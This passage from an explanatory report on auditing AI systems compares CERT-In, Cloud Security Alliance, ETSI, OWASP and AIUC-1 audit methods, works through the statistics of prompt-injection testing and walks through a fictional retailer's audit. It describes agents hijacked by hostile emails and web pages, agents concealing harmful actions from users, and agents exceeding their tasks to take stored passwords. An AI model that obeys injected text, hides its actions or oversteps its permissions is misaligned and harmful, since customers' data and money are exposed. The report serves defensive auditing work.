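Auditors have to check the rating an organisation gives its own system, and if the auditor's rating is higher, it prevails. But an auditor may never see a system that its owner has wrongly rated low, because the low tier requires only an internal review. Bhattacharjee proposes that CERT-In publish sample ratings for different sectors and carry out random checks. Sample ratings would help firms that want to rate their systems correctly, but only random checks would catch a firm that deliberately chose a low score.

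It is unclear whether anyone has to follow the guidelines. CERT-In often uses mandatory language in them but does not name their legal basis, a start date or a penalty. By contrast, the agency's general guidelines on cybersecurity audits, from July 2025, name their legal basis and bind both approved auditors and the organisations they audit, according to The Legal 500. The Quint describes the AI guidelines as binding on approved auditors but not on AI builders. An official quoted in Mint's *Centre issues transparency, safety guidelines for AI* similarly said that they "are for auditors to use" when examining large companies for which passing a security audit is crucial.

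On that reading, the guidelines apply to the insurer through its auditor. Once the insurer commissions an audit, the auditor should apply the tiers and the nine domains. CERT-In has not said what happens if the insurer never commissions an audit or refuses the repeat audit after three months. The duties to report within six hours and to keep logs for 180 days have a firmer basis, because they come from directions that CERT-In issued in 2022. Even these duties may be hard to enforce. According to The Quint, official replies in early 2023 showed that only 15 entities had reported incidents within the deadline.

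### The Cloud Security Alliance's separate manuals for each role

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, which has no tiers of this kind, comes with auditing guidelines that list numbered steps for the auditor under each control. Each role in the supply chain has its own edition. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) is for firms that build applications on top of models, and *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) is for firms that develop, train and distribute models. The Alliance released both on 22 June 2026.

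The insurer is an application provider because it built its assistant on a rented model, and the model's owner is a model provider. Under EN 304 223, both would be Developers. If the insurer had bought a finished assistant, it would be a customer, and the auditor would use the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*.

The wording of each control is the same in these editions, but the audit steps differ. Control A&A-05, for example, requires a process for managing audits. At an application provider, the auditor asks whether the scope of the firm's audits explicitly includes its AI functions. At a customer, the auditor asks how the firm assesses its outside providers. This saves work for a firm that only uses AI, since it doesn't have to answer questions about software it has never seen. But the insurer may need two editions, because it builds the claims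 assistant itself and probably buys other AI tools.

### One control and its six steps

Control AIS-09, on input validation, applies most directly to a hostile claims letter. It requires a firm to "validate, filter, modify or block" input, as necessary, against adversarial patterns and unwanted behaviour. The first column below summarizes the Alliance's six steps for application providers, and the other two apply them to the insurer.

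| Step | What the auditor could ask the insurer for | What the auditor still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Verify that the firm has detailed, clearly documented processes for AI-specific hostile input | The procedure for incoming letters, including scans and letters in other languages | Whether it is detailed enough |
| 2. Verify the technical solutions against AI-specific threats and confirm that the firm updates them | The filter's settings and update history, and the results of sending it test letters | How many letters to send and how many may get through |
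| 3. Confirm that the firm carries out AI-specific red-team exercises periodically | Reports of the latest exercises and the kinds of attack they covered | How often is often enough |
| 4. Verify that the reports are comprehensive and lead to improvements | Each finding beside the change that the insurer made in response | Which findings the insurer may leave unfixed |
| 5. Verify that the monitoring of the control works and that the firm reviews it regularly | The number of letters the filter stopped, and minutes of the reviews | What number would show that it works |
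| 6. Ensure that the firm reviews the control in response to new threats and red-team findings | Dates of reviews beside dates of exercises and newly published attacks | How quickly a review should follow |

These steps are far more useful than the word "appropriate" in ETSI's principle on testing. An auditor who follows them will ask about images and foreign languages, which an insurer may have forgotten when it built a filter for typed letters in English. Steps 4 and 6 also link the documents. A firm can produce an impressive red-team report without acting on it, but it will then find it harder to show that the report led to changes.

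Step 2 is the most important one, and it allows two different audits. One auditor might read the filter's settings, see a rule against hidden instructions, and conclude that the filter addresses the threat. Another might send the assistant 50 letters and find that nine of them take control of it. Both have followed the step, but the first would write a favourable finding about a system that the second had broken into. The control doesn't specify which audit is needed, because it requires validation "according to organisational policies", which the insurer writes.

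The Alliance tells auditors to "apply professional judgment" and adapt the procedures to current practice, because generative AI and its regulation change quickly. This keeps the guidelines usable when a new kind of attack appears. Because auditors may adapt them differently, a customer comparing two audit reports needs to know what each auditor did at every step, as well as the result.

### Where the Alliance's steps help and where they fall short

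Under A&A-02, the auditor obtains the firm's existing reports, such as a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate, and checks whether their scope included AI-specific risks. The insurer's certificate for its data centre would not pass this check. The same control requires independent assessments at least once a year, so the auditor can check the date of the last one. EN 304 223 only recommends independent testers. Under A&A-06, the auditor checks that each past finding has an owner, a plan, a status and proof of completion.

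AIS-04, on secure development, lists evidence for the auditor to request, including finished threat models, tickets for known vulnerabilities and approvals for AI-related releases. These are hard to invent the week before an audit because other records refer to them. For example, a threat model that the insurer finished in March should have led to tickets in March and April. If every document has the same recent date, the auditor should ask why.

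The steps don't always cover the whole control. AIS-05 requires a testing strategy with criteria for accepting new systems, upgrades and new versions. In its six steps, the auditor checks that the strategy exists and covers threats such as prompt injection, that testing runs automatically, that the firm tracks the results and fixes what it finds, and that it keeps up with outside standards. The steps leave out the acceptance criteria, which are the one place where a firm would have to write down how many successful attacks it considers too many. An auditor should read the control as well as the steps, and ask for the criteria.

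Some of the metrics the Alliance suggests are also hard to interpret. Under AIS-03, the auditor confirms that a firm keeps metrics, such as how often an application rejects prompts. If the insurer's filter rejected 2% of letters in May and 6% in June, attacks may have increased, or the insurer may have made the filter stricter and begun to block innocent customers. The auditor has to look at some of the rejected letters to learn what changed.

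### Test cases for each provision

A conformance specification goes further than a list of questions because it gives a test and the conditions for passing it. ETSI planned one, TS 104 216, for EN 304 223, and according to Wired-Gov it was still in development in January 2026. In 2021, ETSI published a similar specification, TS 103 701, for testing consumer devices such as cameras and smart locks against its baseline for them, EN 303 645.

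Under TS 103 701, the supplier first fills in two forms. One states which provisions the device meets, and the other describes how, in enough detail for a laboratory to test the claims. For most provisions, the laboratory then runs a conceptual test, which checks the described design against the requirement, and a functional test, which checks that the device matches the description.

The provision on factory-set passwords, for example, requires the manufacturer to generate them in a way that "reduces the risk of automated attacks", which is about as vague as much of EN 304 223. The conceptual test breaks this into smaller questions. The laboratory checks whether the passwords contain common words or obvious regularities, such as counting upwards. It also checks whether they follow in an obvious way from public information, such as the device's network address, and whether they are complex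 enough. A manufacturer that numbers its passwords fails, even if it believes the risk is low. The question about complexity still requires some judgement, but two laboratories would rarely disagree on the others.

The same method would suit some of ETSI's AI provisions better than others. The table sketches how it might work for four of them.

| Provision of EN 304 223 | What the firm would declare | What the laboratory would do | Whether a clear verdict is possible |
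|---|---|---|---|
| Publish hashes of released model components (5.2.4-1.2) | The files and their hashes | Download each file, calculate its hash and compare | Yes |
| Log system and user actions (5.4.2-1) | The actions it logs | Carry out a series of actions and look for them in the log | Yes, if the specification lists the actions |
| Give a system only the permissions it needs (5.1.2-6) | Each permission and the reason for it | Try to use permissions that are not on the list | Partly, since the laboratory must still judge the reasons |
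| Withstand adversarial attacks (5.1.2-2) | The attacks it considered and its defences | Attack the system and count the successes | Only if the specification sets a limit |

The first three rows could become test cases without much change to the standard, but the last could not, because the standard sets no limit on successful attacks. ETSI would have to set a limit in TS 104 216 or define the duty as something else, such as running a certain set of tests.

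### OWASP's verification standard and schemes for agents

The AI Security Verification Standard from OWASP, the software security project, falls between the Alliance's steps and ETSI's test cases. It follows the pattern of an older OWASP standard for web applications. Each requirement begins with "Verify that", describes one condition, and has a level from one to three, with higher levels for systems that need more protection. Volunteers were still drafting the standard in public in 2025, so citations should name the version. Its short statements are easier to mark than the Alliance's steps, which often combine several questions. But OWASP lets the organisation or its customer choose the level, whereas CERT-In's scores and triggers limit that choice.

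The manuals cover AI agents mainly through checks on permissions. CERT-In adds checks for prompt injection and the misuse of tools. Control AIS-11 in the Alliance's matrix requires firms to establish security boundaries for agents. The auditor first verifies that the firm has formally defined and approved each agent's role, permitted actions and accessible APIs. Checking permissions is necessary but not sufficient. In the October incidents, agents went beyond their assigned tasks. In one case, according to The Indian Express, they obtained passwords that an Indian company had stored as plain text. A well-written list of permitted actions wouldn't have protected that company, because the agents were not its own.

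The start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, in 2025. AIUC-1 is distinctive in requiring outside experts to test an agent at least every three months, including for resistance to attack. CERT-In requires a red-team exercise once a year, and only for critical systems. Testing every three months is more realistic for a product whose model and tools change several times a year.

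### How much the auditor still decides

The manuals differ less in length or detail than in which questions they close. The next table includes NIST's general procedures for comparison.

| Manual | Status | Settled in advance | Left to the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT-In guidelines | Version 1.0, November 2026 | Tier triggers, type and frequency of audit, log retention, when to repeat an audit | How serious a finding is; how many attacks are too many |
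| Cloud Security Alliance guidelines | Released June 2026 for matrix version 1.1 | Topics to examine under each control, by role | Depth, sample, method and what counts as effective |
| NIST SP 800-53A | In use; no AI-specific procedures yet | Statements to mark as satisfied or not | Depth and sample |
| ETSI TS 103 701 | Published in 2021, for consumer devices | Tests and conditions for passing, per provision | A few judgements within the tests |
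| OWASP AI Security Verification Standard | In draft in 2025 | Conditions to verify, in three levels | How to verify each one |
| AIUC-1 | Launched in 2025, for AI agents | Quarterly tests by outsiders | How to judge much of the evidence |

The firmest rules for AI concern time and independence. CERT-In requires logs to be kept for 180 days, so an insurer that cannot produce a log from four months ago has clearly broken the rule. The Alliance's annual assessment and AIUC-1's quarterly tests are nearly as easy to check. Neither CERT-In's manual nor the Alliance's sets a fixed standard for how easily a stranger can hijack the assistant, which matters most to a customer whose policy details might leak.

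If a manual specified the test so exactly that it printed the hostile letters, developers could train their filters on those letters, and results would improve without the assistant becoming much safer. A manual could instead set the number and types of attack and define what counts as a success, while the auditor writes new letters each time. Two auditors would then measure the same thing, though their results for the same assistant would differ slightly.

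## Testing against attacks when the requirement sets no pass mark

EN 304 223 requires firms to test an AI system before release, and the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix calls for them to write acceptance criteria, but neither sets a limit on how many attacks may succeed. The firm and its auditor therefore have to agree on the terms of the test. A 2% attack success rate can be good or alarming, depending on who attacked, what they knew, how often they tried and what they counted as a success.

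### Setting up the test

Testers first decide who the attacker is. For the insurer's claims assistant, it could be a stranger who posts a letter, a customer with an account, or an employee who can edit the system prompt. The stranger is the natural starting point, since anyone can write to an insurer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition with a similar kind of attacker. Contestants controlled one item that an agent would read, such as an email, a file or a web page, and tried to make the agent do something harmful. Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming contests, held the competition with several AI companies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In one of the 41 scenarios, a fake marketing email had to make an assistant mark an urgent message about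 a deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

Testers also decide how much the attacker knows. Contestants saw the whole conversation up to the hostile item, the exact action they had to trigger and the tools the agent had used so far. Real attackers usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the contestants' success rates as an upper bound, though only for single-turn attacks. An auditor has good reason to give testers just as much information. An outsider may not know the insurer's system prompt, but could extract it, or rent the same model and practise on it. If the test assumes that the prompt stays secret, its result is of little use once the prompt leaks.

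The measured success rate can change several-fold depending on what counts as a success. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if a program verified that the agent had carried out the harmful action and a judge model found that the agent's reply hid this from the user. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about half of those cases, which gives its published success rate of 8.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has a published rate of 0.5%, but it carried out the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts and hid it in about 24% of those cases. A leak harms the insurer's customers whether or not the assistant conceals it, so the auditor should count every harmful action. The auditor should record concealment separately, because the insurer will take longer to discover a hidden attack.

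*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of attacks on published defences, counted an automated attack as successful if the agent completed the attacker's task. A human contestant's attack counted only if the agent also completed the user's own task. Comparing the two success rates directly would therefore make the human attackers look weaker than they were.

Even with a fixed rule, the success rate depends on what testers divide by. Contestants in the Gray Swan competition made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), on an earlier competition, reports over 62,000 successes in about 1.8 million attempts, or roughly 3.4%, but also an average success rate of 12.7%, so the two figures evidently have different denominators. An auditor reading a success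 rate in a supplier's report first needs to establish what it is a percentage of.

The firm should write down its limit before anyone attacks the system. Otherwise, a firm that sees a result of 4% can easily decide that 5% had always been acceptable. An auditor can check the order by comparing the dates of the limit and the results.

### What a run of failed attacks shows

Suppose the testers send the assistant 300 hostile letters and every one fails. The true success rate may still be above zero. If each letter has the same probability p of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance that all n letters fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

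p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 letters, the bound is 0.99%. If the true success rate were higher than that, more than 95% of tests of 300 letters would produce at least one success. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n.

Attackers can also send more than one letter. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so an attacker with 100 tries at 1% each has about a 63% chance of success. Even if an assistant resists all 300 test letters, an attacker who keeps trying may still probably hijack it. The next table applies both formulas to tests of different sizes in which every attack failed.

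| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance that an attacker with 100 tries succeeds, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

A firm can use the same reasoning in reverse to work out how many attacks to test. Suppose the insurer expects 20 hostile letters a year and will accept a 10% chance that at least one succeeds. The success rate then has to be at most 0.53% per letter, and the insurer needs about 570 failed attacks in a row to show this with 95% confidence. An auditor can question both the 10% limit, which the insurer chooses, and the figure of 20 letters, which it estimates.

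If some attacks succeed, a small test leaves a wide range for the true success rate. Nine successes in 50 letters gives an observed rate of 18%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 31%. If the insurer's limit is 20%, the auditor cannot tell from this test whether the assistant meets it, and should report that the test was too small.

### Why real attempts are not independent

Testers who find a promising idea reword it and send it again. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that many successful attacks may be the same attack repeated, and that agents became easier to hijack after training on more attacks. Failed attacks repeat as well. If the 300 letters are 30 rewordings each of ten ideas, and all rewordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the testers have made only ten independent attempts, and the upper bound is 26%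 rather than 1%.

Most cases fall between these extremes. Statisticians estimate the effective number of attempts as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of rewordings per idea and ρ is how closely their results agree, from 0 to 1. With 30 rewordings and a ρ of 0.5, 300 letters count as about 19 independent attempts, and the bound is roughly 14%. When every attack has failed, testers cannot estimate ρ from the results, so they should report how many different ideas they tried as well as the number of letters.

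The Gray Swan competition had this kind of repetition. One contestant wrote 63 near-identical attacks that succeeded across 21 scenarios and nine models. For several models, the rate of successes rose between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, which Dziemian and colleagues think may be when contestants found an effective strategy and reused it. A test that stopped at 3,000 attempts would have missed the increase.

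Dependence can also make the simple formula too pessimistic. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, or about 324 for each of the 37 scenarios in the final results. If every attempt had had the same 0.5% chance of success, and contestants had spread their effort evenly, they would have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke only 13. The successes were concentrated in certain scenarios, where the chance per attempt must have been well above 0.5%, while other scenarios were never broken. A single average for the claims assistant could hide that it almost never sends money to a stranger but often reveals a policy number, so separate rates for each kind of harm are more informative.

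The formula also applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compared 40 original test cases with 40 newly generated variants that could differ in the user's task, the attacker's goal and the criteria for success. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini resisted all 40 original cases, which gives an upper bound of 7.2% under the formula, but attacks succeeded in 45% of the variants. For Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the attack success rate rose from 5% to 25%. The study calls these comparisons descriptive because several things changed at once. Both models are also old. Still, if the insurer's testers wrote only typed letters in English, their 300 failed attacks would be little evidence of how the system handles scanned letters in Hindi.

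### What happens when attackers adapt

A fixed set of attacks contains only what someone has already tried, but a real attacker can see which attacks failed and write new ones. Most of the large experiments of 2025 and 2026 therefore let the attacker adapt, and defenses consistently do worse against these attackers.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) uses AI models to write and revise attacks. In its tests, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was both the strongest attacker and the most robust defender. It resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it up to 150 times, but only 66% at the largest budget. Attackers did better when they kept a database of strategies and updated it during the test. An existing tool broke two of 80 scenarios, while the paper's method broke six within 25 queries. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be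 chance.

Adapting an attack to a defence raises its success rate most when the defence did well against the fixed attack. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), also from November, tested published defences on two types of web agent. Attackers compromised both types in about 92% of cases on average. On one type, adapting the attack to a defence called SnapGuard raised its success rate from 15.9% to 80.6%. Against another defence, DeAction, the rate rose only from 70.4% to 74.1%, since the fixed attack already worked most of the time. A fixed test can therefore give good evidence that a defence is weak, but only poor evidence that it is strong.

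The benchmark also showed that the choice of scenario can make a defence look more effective than it is. The ICD defence gives the agent examples of refusing to enter passwords. Attackers succeeded in 46.7% of cases on login pages, which resemble those examples, compared with 69.8% overall on the same type of agent. A supplier that tested ICD only on login pages could publish an accurate figure that would mislead most of its customers.

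The October 2026 collection in *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 38,675 pairs of web pages, identical except that one page contains an injection. Of these pairs, 32,187 carry injections that someone had placed on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. When the researchers replayed such injections unchanged, they succeeded on 0.49% to 4% of 1,024 tasks, depending on the agent. Success rates rose to between 30.66% and 95.41% when an AI model could revise each injection up to 64 times using the agent's responses.

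Part of this rise may come from the number of tries rather than from adaptation. If each try had an independent 0.49% chance of success, at least one of 64 tries would succeed 27% of the time. At 4% per try, that rises to 93%. These figures are close to the measured range, but the calculation is crude because repeated tries of an injection the agent has just resisted are probably not independent. The experiment added tries and adaptation together, and replaying the original injections 64 times would separate their effects. The cause hardly matters to the insurer, since a stranger can send 64 letters and also revise them.

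In the Gray Swan competition, reported in March 2026, human attackers succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. When the researchers reran 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, the attacks succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an Alibaba model with weaker defences, worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

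To prevent misuse, Dziemian and colleagues released only 95 of the successful attacks. All 95 were against Qwen, and none worked on any model with secret weights. An auditor who downloaded them to save time and tried nothing else on such a model could report a perfect score that was guaranteed in advance. On request, the researchers offer tests against their fuller set of 2,679 attacks, which would be much stronger evidence.

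Two competitions from 2025 used other designs. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, people attacked ten models and five defences in AgentDojo. The shortest successful prompt on each challenge won $200, so people kept working after the first success, but to shorten their prompts rather than to find different attacks. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, from July 2025, almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models. Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%. When the researchers replayed a selection of the attacks, most models failed on nearly every type of violation within ten queries.

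The table puts the newest work first and shows, for each study, one change in the test that moved the result.

| Study | Lower figure | What changed | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, November 2026 | 13% of attacks on the most robust model | More queries for the attacker | 34% |
| *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, November 2026 | 15.9% against SnapGuard | Attack adapted to the defence | 80.6% |
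| *The Devil is in the Context*, November 2026 | 0% on GPT-4o mini | New variants of the test cases | 45% |
| Chen and colleagues, October 2026 | 0.49–4% of tasks | Up to 64 revised attempts | 30.66–95.41% |
| Dziemian and colleagues, March 2026 | 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 | Counting scenarios broken at least once | 35% of scenarios |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, July 2025 | 5.7% for direct injection | Hostile text arrived through other material | 27.1% |

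The studies use different models, tasks and definitions of success, so the rows cannot be compared. Competition results also depend on prizes, which affect who takes part and for how long. The March 2026 competition offered $40,000 in prizes, and Gray Swan relaunched its contest in October 2026 with $300,000 (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). If success rates rise in the next round, the larger prizes may be part of the reason.

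### Measuring what a defence costs

A mail assistant that refuses to read any email will pass every attack test, so testers also need to measure how well the system does its work. In *The Devil is in the Context*, a defence called CaMeL reduced successful attacks on GPT-4o mini to 5% of the new cases, but the model completed only 32.5% of the users' tasks. With PromptArmor, 12.5% of attacks succeeded and the model completed 75% of the tasks. Which defence is better depends on whether the system handles payments or restaurant bookings, and without a pass mark the firm has to justify its choice.

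Filters have a similar drawback. Chen and colleagues asked general-purpose models to detect injections, and the highest-scoring one, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, wrongly flagged 13.8% to 15.1% of harmless pages. If the insurer used a filter with that error rate on 1,000 letters a day, its staff would have to check about 140 harmless ones. The researchers also trained small detectors that flagged 1.35% to 7.4% of harmless pages, but they tested these on pages from the same collection as the training data. Several of the researchers work at Perplexity, an AI search company, so an independent test on other pages would be useful.

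Some models have been found to recognise a prompt injection when asked to look for one but still follow it while carrying out a task. A supplier's detection score therefore can't replace testing the complete assistant against attacks.

### Why results expire

A test result describes one version of a system on one date. The insurer's supplier may update the model, the insurer may edit the system prompt or connect the assistant to another database, and customers may begin to send photographs instead of typed letters. Dziemian and colleagues reran their 2,679 successful attacks on a newer Google model, Gemini 3 Pro, and 16% of them worked, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Results also depend on settings. Against Moonshot's Kimi K2, 30% of the attacks succeeded when the model reasoned step by step before answering, and 35% when it did not. Most models in the competition ran without this reasoning,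 so a firm that uses it cannot simply adopt their figures.

Some attack results vary even when the model has not changed. When the researchers reran attacks on the same models they had originally worked against, many failed, though at least half worked again for the Claude and GPT families. A failed repeat can therefore make a flaw look fixed when it isn't. If an attack works half the time, a single repeat will fail half the time without any fix, but five repeats will all fail only about 3% of the time. The auditor should ask how many times the firm repeated an attack before it closed the finding.

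Attackers improve, so a rise in their success rate from year to year does not show that the system has become weaker. A firm can separate the two effects by first rerunning the previous year's attacks on the new version to see whether an update has weakened it. It can then run new attacks on that version, and on the old one if it is still available, to see how well the system resists current methods. An auditor who sees only results from the old attacks should expect them to look better every year, because developers will have trained on those attacks.

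A firm that rents its model often has no access to the old version. ETSI recommends in EN 304 223 that Developers help System Operators evaluate model changes, for example with preview access or versioned APIs, which let a customer keep using a particular version. The insurer could then finish testing the new model before switching to it. Because this is only a recommendation, a supplier can conform without offering either, so the insurer would benefit from requiring one of them in its contract.

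### From a requirement to an updated verdict

*Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (ETSI TS 104 008, 2026) sets out a method in which software collects evidence and updates the verdict on a schedule. When ETSI announced the specification in January 2026, it argued that "traditional point-in-time audits are no longer sufficient" for AI systems that change. The method covers accuracy, bias and other qualities as well as security. One example in the specification is a support assistant that summarises customers' tickets and could leak their names or email addresses. The table shows how the method's six steps apply to this assistant.

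| Step | What happens | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| A0, scoping | The firm collects the requirements that apply | No readable personal data in answers or logs, based on the EU's data protection law and AI Act |
| A1, operationalisation | The firm turns them into risks, metrics, thresholds and measurements | At most 0.5% of outputs and log entries may contain personal data that a scanner detects |
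| A2, evidence gathering | Software takes the measurements | The scanner checks logs and sampled outputs every week and whenever the firm deploys a new version |
| A3, analysis | Software compares the results with the thresholds | 0.3% against a limit of 0.5% |
| A4, reporting | The status changes or stays the same | "Conformant", with a link to the evidence |
| A5, follow-up | The firm corrects failures, and the next cycle checks the correction | Nothing to correct |

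Most of the work is in A1. The firm first names quality dimensions, such as privacy, and then the risks under each. For every risk it treats, it derives at least one measurable requirement, gives the requirement a metric with a unit, and documents how to measure it. Each metric must be traceable to the original law or standard, so that an auditor who sees "0.3%" can find the duty it concerns. ETSI wants all this in a machine-readable file, because the same file configures the automated checks. Stakeholders approve the file at the start and again after significant changes to the system, its data or the requirements.

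A cycle can begin on a schedule, with a system update, or when something looks wrong, such as a security anomaly. In a second example, a model that forecasts sales drifts away from the data it learned from. The firm's limit on an index of this drift is 0.20, and the software measures 0.27. The status becomes "non-conformant (temporary)", and the report sets a deadline of eight days for retraining the model. Deploying the retrained model starts a new assessment, which shows whether the correction worked.

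The support assistant's report gives a leak rate of 0.3% but not the number of outputs tested. If the scanner found three leaks in 1,000 outputs, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 0.8%, which is over the limit. If it found 30 in 10,000, the bound is about 0.4%, and the pass is convincing. ETSI requires firms to identify known sources of uncertainty, including the AI system's randomness and any AI inside the testing tool. It recommends that they quantify or otherwise document the variation, but the example does neither. An auditor should ask for the sample size whenever a result is close to the limit.

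Neither example includes an attack. Scanning ordinary tickets for personal data finds accidental leaks, but if nobody attacked the assistant that month, the scan doesn't show whether an attack would work. To apply the method to the ETSI baseline's duty to "withstand" attacks, the insurer could choose as its metric the share of hostile letters that make the assistant reveal another customer's data. Software could send a set of these letters before each new version goes live. It could also run an AI attacker that revises the letters, with a fixed budget so that results are comparable across versions.

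### What the software cannot decide

ETSI sets no pass threshold for any attack, but it requires a firm to justify the one it chooses by the system's use and the applicable class of risk. In the example, the engineers allow 0.5% partly because scanners raise false alarms. But a limit that allows for false alarms also allows real leaks at the same rate. Staff could instead check each alarm by hand and hold the assistant to a much lower limit, though the verdict would no longer be fully automatic.

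ETSI states that if a firm accepts a risk, the risk "is not part of the assessment". The insurer could therefore accept the risk of hostile letters, measure everything else, and show its customers a "conformant" status that the software updates every week, without ever having sent the assistant a hostile letter. EN 304 223 would still require the insurer to analyse the threat and warn its users, but customers could not learn any of this from the status alone. An auditor should therefore first read the list of accepted risks, with the name of the person who accepted each one.

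The firm under assessment also writes the specification, runs the measurements and supplies the evidence, even when an outside auditor gives the verdict. ETSI requires any outside auditor to verify or formally accept the scope and the metrics. Software can then confirm every week that a number is below its limit, but a person has to judge whether the number measures the right thing. The auditor could test the evidence by planting a few records with invented names among the outputs to see whether the scanner reports them, or by sending their own hostile letters and comparing the success rate with the firm's.

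For products with several suppliers, the software can query a supplier's own assessment and include its status. The insurer's report could then list the rented model as conformant without the insurer measuring anything. That status would depend on the supplier's threshold and list of accepted risks. It would also apply to the model as it was before the insurer connected it to the policy database, where a successful attack by letter does its damage.

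## A worked audit of one AI assistant

The company, figures, dates and findings in this example are invented, but the standards and audit rules are real. An online retailer in the Netherlands sells furniture across Europe and to some customers in India. Its support assistant uses another company's language model through an API. The assistant reads customers' emails, looks up their orders, writes replies and issues refunds of up to 200 euros without approval. A clerk handles larger refunds. The retailer launched the assistant in October, and it now handles about 400 emails and 60 refunds a day. The audit takes place the following March.

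### Choosing an auditor and drawing the boundary

The retailer first turns to the consultancy that connected the assistant to its order system, but the consultancy has a conflict of interest. Under CERT-In's *Comprehensive Cyber Security Audit Policy Guidelines* (2025), the Indian agency's general audit rules, a firm has a conflict if it audits controls it put in place or a system it also has to repair. The rules also bar auditor fees that depend on the result or on the approval of a closure report, according to Mondaq's *Strengthening India's Cyber Defence*.

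The retailer therefore hires a firm from CERT-In's approved list. The firm applies CERT-In's newer AI guidelines because the retailer serves Indian customers and because, according to Mint, auditors on the list must follow them.

Before accepting the work, the auditor checks that the retailer has secure development practices. CERT-In's general rules discourage audits of applications developed without them, and an auditor who refuses the work has to explain why in writing, with a copy to CERT-In. Discouraging these audits avoids paying for an obvious result, but the worst systems may never be audited. The retailer has a threat model and reviews its code, so the audit goes ahead.

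CERT-In defines the scope of an audit as the systems, functions, departments, assets and processes to be evaluated. The Indian Express reports that auditors of an AI system must also document its intended purpose, operational boundaries, architecture, risk classification and security requirements, including those for outside suppliers.

The auditor compares the retailer's diagram with the asset inventory and a list of the assistant's outgoing connections. The diagram omits an outside translation service for emails in Hindi, which appears in both the inventory and the list. The service matters because another company's software rewrites a hostile email in Hindi before it reaches the model.

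The auditor then draws the boundary around everything the retailer controls: the mailbox connection, the program that passes emails to the model, the system prompt, the logs, and the assistant's account in the order system. The rest of the order system, the model, and the translation service are outside the boundary. The auditor can read documents about the model and the translation service and see how they respond to test emails, but cannot inspect the training data or the model weights.

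### Roles and risk tier

Under EN 304 223, the retailer is both a Developer and a System Operator, and the model's owner is also a Developer. The auditor records these roles at the start, along with the name of the person at the retailer who is responsible for each duty. The retailer cannot later assign the testing of its refund function to the model's owner, which has never seen that function.

The retailer has rated its assistant as moderate, the second of CERT-In's four tiers. The auditor scores the assistant again from one to four on each inherent-risk factor. The Legal 500 names seven of the eight factors, and the table covers those. Section 5 of the AI guidelines lists the eighth factor and the score bands for each tier.

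| Factor | Retailer's score | Auditor's score | Auditor's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriousness of possible harm | 2 | 2 | Lost money and misdirected parcels, but no physical danger |
| Autonomy | 2 | 3 | It pays out money without approval, within a limit |
| Sensitivity of data | 2 | 2 | Names, addresses and purchases |
| Scale of impact | 2 | 2 | About 400 emails a day |
| Exposure | 3 | 4 | Anyone in the world can send it an email |
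| Reversibility | 2 | 3 | The retailer can rarely recover a refund or a parcel |
| Ability to assess the system | 1 | 3 | The model's owner discloses little about the model |

The retailer gave itself a one on the last factor because it knew of no problems with the model. The auditor rejects this, since missing information does not justify a low score.

The auditor next checks the escalation triggers, which raise the tier regardless of the scores. One applies to systems that nobody can reliably stop. The auditor asks the retailer's staff to stop the assistant in the staging environment, a copy of the live system used for tests. They close the mailbox connection, but 14 emails are already in the queue, and two of them still lead to refunds. They then revoke the assistant's account key, and all activity ends within seconds. The auditor decides that the trigger does not apply, but recommends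 that the retailer add this second method to its incident plan.

Another trigger is privileged access to production environments. The assistant can move money and change orders in the live order system, so the auditor raises the tier to high. The retailer objects that the assistant has no administrator rights. The Quint reports that the auditor's rating prevails if it is higher. The retailer needs an outside auditor in either tier, but in the high tier it also needs a fuller risk and impact assessment and an audit that includes security testing.

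### Agreeing on criteria and collecting evidence

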